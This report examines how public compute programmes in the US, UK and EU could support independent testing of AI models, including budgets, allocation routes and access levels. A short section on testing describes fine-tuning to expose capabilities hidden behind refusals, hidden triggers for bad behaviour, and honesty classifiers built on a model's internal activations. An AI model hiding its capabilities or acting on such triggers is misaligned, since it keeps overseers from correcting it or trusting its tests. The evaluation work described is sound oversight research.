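# Public compute programmes and independent AI oversight in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

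## What is public compute, and why might AI oversight need it?

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that a state owns, funds or brokers and shares out under public rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that private industry holds most AI computing power, with a few companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, owning enough machines for their own models and most other developers renting from cloud firms.

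Universities, small firms, charities and public bodies have far less computing power, and governments have set up programmes to narrow the gap. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) arranges access to computing time, data and software for researchers. The UK AI Research Resource gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers at British universities. The European Union's AI Factories are support centres built around the supercomputers of EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys and runs the EU's shared machines. The EU also plans to add much larger sites, called AI Gigafactories.

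Some researchers hope that public compute, besides supporting new science, can equip people outside the AI companies to check what the companies' models do.

### Chips, hours and operations

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI efficiently but is worse at general work. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Programmes usually award machine time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, and an allocation is an award of machine time for a stated purpose and period. A thousand accelerators running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours, as do ten running for a hundred days, but the two allocations suit different work. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips working at once over fast links, whereas a tester with enough time can do a lot with ten.

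A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, which they estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the operations each chip can do per second, and the share of that peak speed the run achieved. A GPU that can do 10^15 operations a second does 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour at full speed, so 24,000 GPU-hours come to about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A real run does fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

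These units don't measure a fixed amount of computing. A new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. Operations also differ in precision, and an 8-bit operation is less demanding than a 64-bit one, so a supercomputer can have a much higher speed rating for AI than for weather simulation.

Training a model and running it place very different demands on computers. A model is a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds in data, measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When somebody runs the finished model, the computer uses the fixed weights to calculate an answer. Fine-tuning lies between the two, because it briefly trains a finished model further on a small set of examples.

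Testing a model mostly means running it, so a single test answer takes little compute, but a full test can require thousands of answers. Asking 500 questions in four phrasings, with ten repeats of each phrasing because the model's answers vary, produces 20,000 answers, and a second model may have to grade them all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that spans nine countries and the EU, advises testers to weigh the number of items and repeats against their budget. According to the guidance, outside testers are likely to be short of resources often, but it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Some models also do not fit on one computer, so running them locally takes several.

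### When is an evaluation independent?

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the model's developer or the supplier of the test infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing over time.

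Plenty of outside testing falls short of this demanding standard. An evaluator can work outside the developer and still depend on it for nearly everything. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists the decisions over which a developer must give up some control: who does the testing, who pays them, what they may ask, what methods they may use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. The paper argues that whoever grants access has a de facto veto over the whole exercise. As a cautionary example, it cites Enron, whose auditors missed a continuing fraud partly because they lacked independence from the company's management.

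One effect of this dependence is that evaluators can get too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo, an outside evaluation organisation, and the British government's testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). In that time, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems.

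Those British testers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023 that tests advanced models for dangers such as help with chemical, biological and cyber misuse. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests advanced models. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

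State testers may still need a developer's cooperation, even though they do not need its money. As of early 2026, the UK Parliament had not made evaluation mandatory by law, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission access to models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A draft text reviewed by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would expressly extend this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure.

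### What a tester can reach

Black-box access means that the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. For example, a tester might ask a model 200 questions about breaking into computer networks and count the correct answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design. However, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may not know the answers, it may know them and refuse, or the tester may have phrased the questions badly. There are also far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers can easily miss a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

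Fine-tuning access lets the tester retrain the model slightly on examples the tester chooses. For the model that refused the 200 questions, the tester could fine-tune it on a few hundred examples of direct answers to harmless requests and ask the questions again. If the score rises sharply, the model already had the capability and its refusals had hidden it. The examples must not involve network intrusion, or the tester may have taught the model the skill being tested. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of fine-tuning as grey-box access, an intermediate level that also includes seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word.

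White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and internal workings. For example, a tester can record the model's internal signals, called activations, while it gives answers the tester knows to be honest or dishonest, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The tester can then apply the classifier to the model's answers in a safety test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that attacking a model, studying its internals and fine-tuning it all show evaluators much more than queries alone. Anderljung and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that methods based on internals were still at an early stage.

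The need for public compute depends largely on where these tests run. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model runs on machines the developer controls, and even fine-tuning and white-box tests usually go through a special interface to those machines. The tester then needs permission and usage credits far more than chips. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the tester can run all three kinds of test without permission but needs a machine to run them on.

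### The case for public machines

Public compute could support AI oversight by giving independent researchers computing power they now lack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reports that private companies' use of compute has grown exponentially and now greatly exceeds what researchers outside industry can get. This imbalance has drawn many professors into industry jobs, which leaves fewer people in universities to check companies' claims or train others to do so.

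*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) provides one piece of evidence that who does the research matters for scrutiny. It examined 94 papers that presented new machine-learning models and recorded which had published code, without which outsiders struggle to check a result. About 81% of the all-academic teams had released theirs. In a regression that controlled for the year and the number of authors, an all-industry team's odds of releasing code were roughly 22% of an all-academic team's, which implies a release rate near 49%. The sample is small, and the standard error is large enough that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 90%. Publishing one's own code is also only a proxy for examining somebody else's model.

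Outside testers without their own machines usually rely on credits from a model developer or an academic programme at a cloud firm, and either supplier can change the terms. This dependence can affect research even without censorship. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work on researchers who rely on industry infrastructure and so feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. Company support also rises and falls with company fortunes, which makes it a poor basis for testing that has to continue for years.

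Publicly controlled machines could end testers' dependence on developers for computing power. If a public body owns the accelerators and allocates them under published rules, a developer who dislikes a result cannot switch them off. The tester can repeat the work on the next model, or let a rival team repeat it.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that a lack of compute is what holds testers back. Reuel and colleagues cite one survey in which most academic researchers did not consider compute their main constraint, but they also cite work that found it limited academics' contribution to frontier research. Public compute also does not by itself get a closed model's weights released. And the state becomes a supplier too, with companies it favours and the power to refuse access.

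The argument that public compute could support AI oversight is older than the American and British programmes. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that government funders substantially increase computing power for academics so that they could verify industry's claims. They suggested that academics could run copies of commercial models locally to find faults that remote testing misses, use AI systems to search automatically for failures in other AI systems, and check developers' statements about how much compute a model had used. Brundage and colleagues conceded that the cost might be high and that governments should weigh it against other uses of public money.

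In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues loosely linked outside scrutiny of AI to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). They suggested that NAIRR could train a diverse set of people to evaluate large language models outside the companies, and that it might manage an interface through which outside researchers reach the models. They wanted developers to supply the computing itself, for example as usage credits, which is in tension with their own warning about developers controlling access. Public compute would address this problem, but they did not propose it.

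Reuel and colleagues then treated public compute as a policy already under way and asked what technical problems it raises. One is how to divide processor time fairly among many users when demand is high. Another is how administrators can confirm that people use the machines for their stated purposes without spying on their work. A third is that common machine-learning software frameworks can lose more than 40% of their key functions when moved to hardware they were not written for.

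Checks for misuse are a bigger problem for evaluators than for most users. A team that tests whether a model can write malicious code will generate malicious code, which a monitoring system could flag as misuse. If the operator inspects the work more closely, it learns more about tests that are supposed to be independent of it.

### Science and industry programmes?

The programmes can also be read more simply, as their names suggest, as support for research and industry. The federal task force that designed NAIRR called its January 2023 plan *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. In Europe, teams have used grants of EuroHPC and national computing time to build language models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists two of them, the Finnish-language FinGPT and the Italian Minerva, as examples of public AI. On this reading,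 governments buy accelerators to keep scientists at home, help start-ups and avoid relying on foreign firms. A team that wants to test somebody else's model may apply, but it competes with cancer research and speech recognition for the same computing time.

The two readings overlap, because a machine that a government bought for industrial reasons can also run safety tests. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that public bodies gain the practical experience they need to regulate AI by building and running it, and that they cannot get this experience by regulating from a distance. If this is right, even a programme with no evaluators among its users would help oversight by adding expertise inside the state. That is different from having outsiders who can test a company's model and publish what they find.

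Which reading fits better depends on who may apply to each programme, what share of its computing hours goes to testing, who can end an allocation, and whether the models that most need scrutiny can run on its machines.

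## What does the US National AI Research Resource provide?

Researchers and teachers in the United States can apply to NAIRR for machine time, cloud credits, models and data. NAIRR has no supercomputers of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, leads the programme and collects these resources from other agencies and from companies. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, and in September 2026 NSF funded a centre to run it for five years. The programme remains far smaller than the one a federal task force designed in 2023.

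### The 2023 plan

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked for a plan for the resource. NSF and the White House set up a twelve-member task force from universities, government and private organisations, which reported in January 2023. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to the organisations that supplied computing, data and training, $370 million to a central body that ran the service from day to day, and $30 million to outside assessors of the programme. The government would spend $750 million every two years on resources with a six-year life, to keep the machines reasonably current.

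The task force based its budget on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. After adjusting for requests the agency could not meet, the task force got a little over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand. It then allowed for growth in the number of AI researchers and assumed that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research machines. That may be too little for people who train or test large language models.

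The first capacity goal was 48 to 60 million hours on computers (nodes) with four GPUs each, or 192 to 240 million GPU-hours, apparently per year. This could give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 node-hours each. Alternatively, it could give 25,000 people the same amount and support up to 40 teams a year on problems as large as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Each of those teams would therefore have roughly 600,000 node-hours, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The task force wanted three times the initial capacity by the end of the second year.

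In its plan, the task force named AI auditing, testing and evaluation among the critical areas that NAIRR could help, and it wanted non-profit organisations to be eligible alongside universities, start-ups and small businesses. NAIRR would also connect users to validation testbeds, test environments that help developers decide whether a system is ready for its next stage, but only for early-stage research and not for "validating commercial products". An academic who studied a company's chatbot as research would probably still have qualified.

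The plan required Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR, and the task force supplied a draft bill. To save time, it also suggested a pilot on existing machines, which would wind down once the full resource was running in the second year.

### How the pilot works

Only the pilot went ahead. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order gave NSF 90 days to launch it. According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the pilot started in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. The agencies included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CAISI is now part of. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the pilot relied from the start on firms whose models outsiders might want to test.

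The pilot has four parts. NAIRR Open handles ordinary research requests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy jointly lead NAIRR Secure, which is for work on private or sensitive data. NAIRR Software works on making tools run across the different machines, and NAIRR Classroom supports teaching.

Federal agencies supply much of the hardware. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists five NSF-supported machines (Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse and Anvil), the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer, and a set of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory. Other agencies gave datasets, and companies gave cloud credits, software licences and access to their models.

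A researcher picks a resource from an online catalogue and writes a proposal. A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests but recommended asking for one suitable resource unless the project needed several sites. According to the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round, reviewers considered the estimated amount of computing, how well the project fitted the call's theme, whether it was ready to make progress soon, whether its method was feasible, and whether the team needed the machines and knew how to use them. Projects were meant to finish within six months.

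Reviews ran on a monthly cycle. Applicants who filed by the 15th typically had an answer by the end of the following month, a wait of about six weeks for those who filed on the deadline and ten or eleven for those who just missed it. This is slow for a tester who wants to examine a new model in its first weeks on the market. By September 2025 the pilot had also added a type of request with awards within two weeks, and "Deep Partnerships", in which a company works closely with selected research teams and sets its own topics, deadlines and review times (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

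Demand was strong from the beginning. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reported that the first open call drew more than 150 requests. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility told applicants in *NAIRR Program* that some donated resources might be removed from the list once the partner's contribution was committed to projects.

Many AI researchers did not find national machines easy to use. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a May 2024 NSF workshop of AI and computing specialists. Participants said that shared queues looked unreliable near conference deadlines, that applicants had to predict the results of exploratory work to write a competitive proposal, and that learning a new system took more effort than many groups thought worthwhile. They judged national investment in AI research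 resources insufficient and pointed out that paid access to a model such as GPT-4 through a programming interface limits what researchers can study. The same limit applies to the model access that AI developers donated to NAIRR.

### Company pledges

The chip maker Nvidia made the largest pledge in the table below. Its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* lists the pledge as $30 million in technology contributions (equipment and services, not cash) over two years. IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers* gives the computing share of that sum and Microsoft's pledge. FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* gives the pledges from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NSF lists what Amazon's cloud company offered. Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined after the launch.

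| Partner | Pledge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million over two years, including $24 million of computing on its DGX platform | NVIDIA, IAPP |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud | IAPP |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impact | FedScoop |
| OpenAI | $250,000 for minority-serving colleges | FedScoop |
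| Voltage Park | One million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs | NSF |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | NSF |
| Anthropic | Access to its models for ten climate researchers | FedScoop |

OpenAI's $1 million in credits is the only one of these pledges meant for safety or evaluation. If each answer cost one cent, the credits would pay for 100 million answers, or 5,000 tests of 20,000 answers each, but long tasks in which a model works as an agent cost much more per attempt. The credits provide only black-box access, and only to OpenAI's own models.

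NSF's launch and award announcements give the number of partners and projects but no total for computing in GPU-hours. The firmest figure is Voltage Park's million H100 hours, equivalent to about 114 GPUs running continuously for a year. The two big dollar pledges, $24 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft, can be converted to hours by assuming a price. At $3 per GPU-hour they would buy 14.7 million hours, and adding Voltage Park's contribution makes nearly 16 million. The total would be 23 million at $2 per hour and just under 10 million at $5.

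That is about 4% to 12% of the 192 to 240 million GPU-hours that the task force originally wanted. The comparison is rough. It omits the public supercomputers and several corporate donors, and ignores that an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on a 2023 chip, all of which makes the share look too low. It also compares multi-year pledges with what looks like a yearly goal and assumes that researchers spend every credit on GPUs, which makes the share look too high. Divided equally among 900 teams, 16 million GPU-hours would give each team nearly 18,000, or about two GPUs for a year.

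### The operations centre and its budget

When the pilot launched, its backers hoped it would eventually support up to 400 projects, according to IAPP. Within 18 months, it had supported more than 400 research teams and educators. NSF said in September 2026 that the pilot had supported over 800 research projects with over 25 private-sector partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, gives a figure of approximately 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The two figures are compatible, since NSF counted research projects and Bruch's figure includes educators.

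The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" way to operate NAIRR. NSF opened a competition that September for a NAIRR Operations Center to succeed the pilot, and a year later it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the centre together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

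Bruch confirms that San Diego received $35 million over five years for the operations centre. This is consistent with the call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which offers one award of up to $35 million in total for up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) mistakenly reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, which would come to $175 million. The centre has an average of $7 million a year, whereas the task force wanted about $60 million a year for the equivalent body, which would also have done its own research and development.

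The call for proposals does not allow the centre to spend any of the $35 million on acquiring or operating computing resources for researchers, running competitions for new resources, or doing its own research. Its job is to coordinate the contributors, build a single web portal, help and train users, and gather complaints and requests through a user forum. It has a year to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for taking over the allocation of machine time. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, by which time any handover of the pilot's other operations should be complete.

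The computing hardware still has to come from outside the centre. NSF says the centre will coordinate with NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, which is meant to widen regional access to computing, and with two programmes for scientific data. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's normal appropriations cover the centre. NAIRR therefore does not have to wait for a new law, but it must compete with NSF's other work for operating money. Funding beyond the first stage depends on NSF's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available.

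### The bill in Congress

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR* dates the effort to July 2023, when members of both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act in both chambers. Two representatives reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. Their version would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, which is essentially how the pilot already works.

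Four senators introduced a new Senate version of the bill on 29 April 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. In June 2026, the tracking site BillTrack50 listed six sponsors and no further action. When NSF announced the operations centre in September, MeriTalk reported that the programme still lacked permanent status.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR and would create an office inside the agency to oversee it. The office would publish the categories of resources available, and NSF would report on progress every year. Universities, non-profits and federal bodies would qualify, along with small businesses that have received federal funding. The office could charge fees, but it would have to keep a free tier. The bill authorises no money, so if it passed as written it would not expand NAIRR, though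 it would make it harder for a future administration to close.

### What the programme offers to evaluators

One of NSF's four goals for NAIRR is to advance AI "interpretability, security, and trust." This goal replaces the task force's broader aim of advancing trustworthy AI, and it covers much of what an outside tester does. Interpretability research studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers. The other three goals are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, and greater capacity and use of AI resources.

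The pilot's support for testing AI models was most explicit at the start. Its first call, in NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*, put safe, secure and trustworthy AI ahead of healthcare, the environment, education and other fields. The pilot still welcomes testing. Its introductory slides from 2026 give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work, alongside training models on medical images and teaching undergraduates. A university team could therefore apply for GPUs to test how well an open-weight model can hack.

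NSF's instructions for the operations centre give testing less prominence. NSF wants the centre to tie its measures of success to all four goals, and suggests examples such as the numbers of students and researchers served, patents, start-ups, jobs, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. None of these would show whether anyone had used NAIRR's computers to find a fault in a model. The list is not exhaustive, so the centre can propose a measure of this.

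NAIRR does not reserve access for evaluators. NSF describes the programme in its call for proposals and its announcement of the centre, and the Senate bill sets out NAIRR's purposes, but none of these documents sets aside machine time for evaluators or for CAISI. Evaluators must therefore compete with every other applicant. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) says the legislation will focus on improving the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness" of AI. None of those three words appears in the bill's text, which gives NAIRR two purposes, to advance AI research and to develop the workforce's AI skills.

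NSF's control over research money also matters to evaluators because the government may not welcome some of their findings. Government Executive reports that in April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that investigators had judged too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some for work on deepfake detection. These were research grants, not NAIRR allocations, so the cancellations are only indirect evidence of what could happen to an evaluation the government dislikes. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded computing needs safeguards to keep researchers independent of both government and companies.

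A clause in the U.S. Senate bill comes closest to giving CAISI, which tests companies' models under separate agreements with them, a right to use NAIRR. It would give federal agency employees access if they have a "demonstrable mission-need". CAISI's staff would probably meet that condition but would still have to apply.

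## What does the UK AI Research Resource provide?

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free use of supercomputers at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. Unlike NAIRR, it has its own machines, which the British government paid for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched AIRR in July 2025, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, runs its public calls for applications. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has since taken over DSIT's role. The government has guaranteed a share of the computing time to AISI, its AI testing body, whereas NAIRR has made no such promise to CAISI.

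### Isambard-AI and Dawn

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins a GPU to a general-purpose processor. Dawn, in Cambridge, started with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave both counts in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), and said neither had changed between the July 2025 launch and April 2026. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, engineers finalised Isambard-AI's design in early 2024 and regular users arrived in August 2025.

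Isambard-AI would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if all its chips ran constantly. Repairs and gaps between jobs make that impossible, but at 80% use it would still deliver about 38 million. The largest company pledges to NAIRR would buy about 16 million GPU-hours in total at $3 an hour, although that figure excludes the American public supercomputers.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of AIRR's first stage at £250 million. Isambard-AI received £225 million of public money (University of Bristol, *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*), which would leave about £25 million for Dawn. The government expects to have invested roughly £350 million in the Bristol and Cambridge machines by 2030 (UK government, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*).

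A supercomputer that isn't upgraded falls in the rankings over time. Salmon reports that Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful listed supercomputer in the world in November 2025 and Dawn was the 92nd. A year later they were 15th and 117th.

### Zenith

In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to raise AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by that spring (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The money went into Zenith, a new machine built with AMD chips. The University of Cambridge officially launched it in June 2026. The university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates early access to August, and in October UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its call for new users. Cambridge University Hospitals also describes Zenith as Dawn's replacement. Most new users therefore got the extra capacity several months later than the government had promised.

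Zenith has an estimated 72 computers, or nodes, with 576 GPUs in total. The guide doesn't give the number of nodes, but it lists eight AMD MI355X GPUs and two 64-core processors in each. The June 2026 edition of the supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2026) includes a Cambridge system with these chips and 156,672 cores. TOP500 counts a GPU's compute units as cores, and an MI355X has 256, so each node has 2,176 cores. Dividing the total by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes.

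That is only one part of Zenith. Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new TOP500 systems* reports that Zenith includes two Cambridge systems, ranked 67th and 68th. If the two are about the same size, Zenith has roughly 1,150 GPUs. AIRR users may not get all of them, because a second programme, the National Compute Resource, helped pay for the machine. UKRI is spending £76 million on four National Compute Resources, which serve researchers in every field (Innovate UK, *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*).

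Zenith has some advantages for people who test large open-weight models. The eight GPUs in a Zenith node have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single node. The same model would need at least three early Isambard-AI nodes, which had 384 gigabytes of GPU memory each, according to UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*. The Cambridge guide says that code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, generally runs on Zenith unchanged, which may make the switch from Nvidia easier.

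### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The largest machine in the government's plans will go to EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh. The government committed up to £750 million to it, according to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). It will replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, and run AI work and traditional simulations, such as models of weather or aircraft. DSIT planned to open it in 2027 and projected that its performance would have placed it among the world's top five supercomputers in mid-2025.

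The previous Conservative government had already announced a supercomputer for Edinburgh, but Labour cancelled it after coming to power in 2024. Salmon notes that the two parties have argued at length over whether anyone had allocated money for it.

In September 2026 builders completed the frame of the building that will house the new supercomputer, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). Isambard-AI took about a year from main site construction to full operation, so opening in 2027 looks feasible, though the Bristol team saved time by using a prefabricated data centre.

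It is less clear how much Edinburgh will add to AIRR. The government budgets for Edinburgh separately, and the uses EPCC describes for it are mostly scientific modelling, such as predicting heatwaves and simulating blood flow through the heart. Alam's (2026) slides on AIRR's application portal list EPCC as a possible AIRR provider, still to be confirmed.

### From 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS

In the roadmap, DSIT planned to expand AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. The expansion is part of a package of up to £2 billion that also covers the Edinburgh system and some smaller ones. AI exaFLOPS measure peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, so the machines do less useful training than these ratings imply.

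AIRR is still far below its target. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial online map, lists Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaFLOPS and Dawn at 1. If Zenith provides the promised sixfold increase, AIRR now has about 27, or around 6% of the target. Reaching the target would take almost 19 more machines the size of Isambard-AI.

The slow start is partly deliberate. DSIT expects investment to rise each year and to pass £300 million in 2029. Buying later gets the government better chips for its money, and the budget seems to depend on this. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaFLOPS. The £36 million for Cambridge works out at about £6 million per AI exaFLOPS, if the six-exaFLOPS estimate is right. With £1 billion, the remaining 399 AI exaFLOPS planned in 2025 would have to cost about £2.5 million each. The budget is "over £1 billion", so the price could be somewhat higher, but it still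 has to fall by more than half from the Cambridge level.

DSIT's roadmap defines an exaFLOP as a billion billion calculations per second but does not specify their precision. Newer chips can do 4-bit arithmetic much faster than 8-bit arithmetic, so the government could get closer to its 420-exaFLOP target by quoting the 4-bit speeds of its new machines, without a matching gain in what researchers can do.

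DSIT also plans to rent some of the capacity. It wants purpose-built supercomputers for training, and cloud services for more flexible work. It is also looking for private partners to design, build and possibly operate new machines. In July 2026 the government added a call for cloud access to its AIRR guidance, according to the update log of the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025). An outside tester using rented cloud time would still depend on a commercial supplier, but the government would be the customer and could negotiate the terms.

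### Who can apply, and for how much

AIRR's public calls offer computing time but no money. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the three current routes, and the government's guidance describes an earlier one called Innovator. Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity* reposts UKRI's notice of another route, which was for AI in science.

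| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Rolling |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Rolling |
| Innovator | Larger teams from universities, industry and elsewhere | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed January 2026 |
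| AI for Science | UK researchers in priority sciences | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | No longer among the listed routes |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers in priority subjects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed July 2026 |

A full Gateway award is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for three months. The largest Open Access award is enough to run about 160 GPUs, or 3% of Isambard-AI's GPUs, continuously for a year. The whole Innovator call had an indicative budget of 2 million GPU-hours, according to UKRI, which is enough for 13 projects of the largest size or 40 of the smallest.

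Gateway is the easiest route for a newcomer. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the delivery team gives each application a light review. The reviewer considers how novel the project's use of AI is, what it will produce and how it supports government priorities, such as the industrial strategy. UKRI then sorts applications into three tiers and gives computing time to the top tier first, favouring people who have not used AIRR before. It draws lots if there isn't enough for everyone. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, which is faster than NAIRR's standard review but slower than its two-week route. Those who use most of their hours early can ask for 50% more.

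Open Access is more demanding. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, applicants review each other's proposals. Each receives up to five from a pool other than their own, so nobody can gain by marking down a rival, and anyone who misses the reviewing deadline is disqualified. Applicants must show that they have used GPUs before and that their work cannot advance without more of them. UKRI and the government make the final decisions and may also pause a project for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and help reschedule the work.

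Open Access covers materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms, software tools and early-stage AI products. Gateway covers a broader range of subjects. Its suggested topics include making algorithms resistant to attack, making their decisions explainable, and detecting bias. It also accepts benchmarking, meaning tests of applicants' own code before they request more computing time.

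An independent evaluator could probably get a Gateway award for a new way to test open-weight models. Open Access would be harder, because AI safety is not one of its priority subjects and most reviewers would be scientists with other interests. A researcher who wanted to repeat a company's published tests on a new model might struggle on either route, because both favour novel work.

The early calls were more open to AI safety research. UKRI's request for pilot projects gave AI safety as an example of suitable basic research. The government also included "safer AI" among the policy goals it asked consultants to assess, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. NAIRR's emphasis similarly shifted away from safety.

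Evaluators outside universities face a further obstacle because British subsidy rules limit how much of a project's cost the state can cover with free computing. For a small organisation doing industrial research through Gateway, the limit is 70%. If 10,000 GPU-hours were worth £20,000, a project using them would need total costs of at least £28,600, and the organisation would have to contribute at least £8,600, for example as staff time. A large company would have to cover at least half of the project's cost, while universities are exempt from the limits.

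### Use and demand

People took up AIRR quickly. The University of Bristol counts about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year. Alam counts about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the application portal between July 2025 and March 2026. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together.

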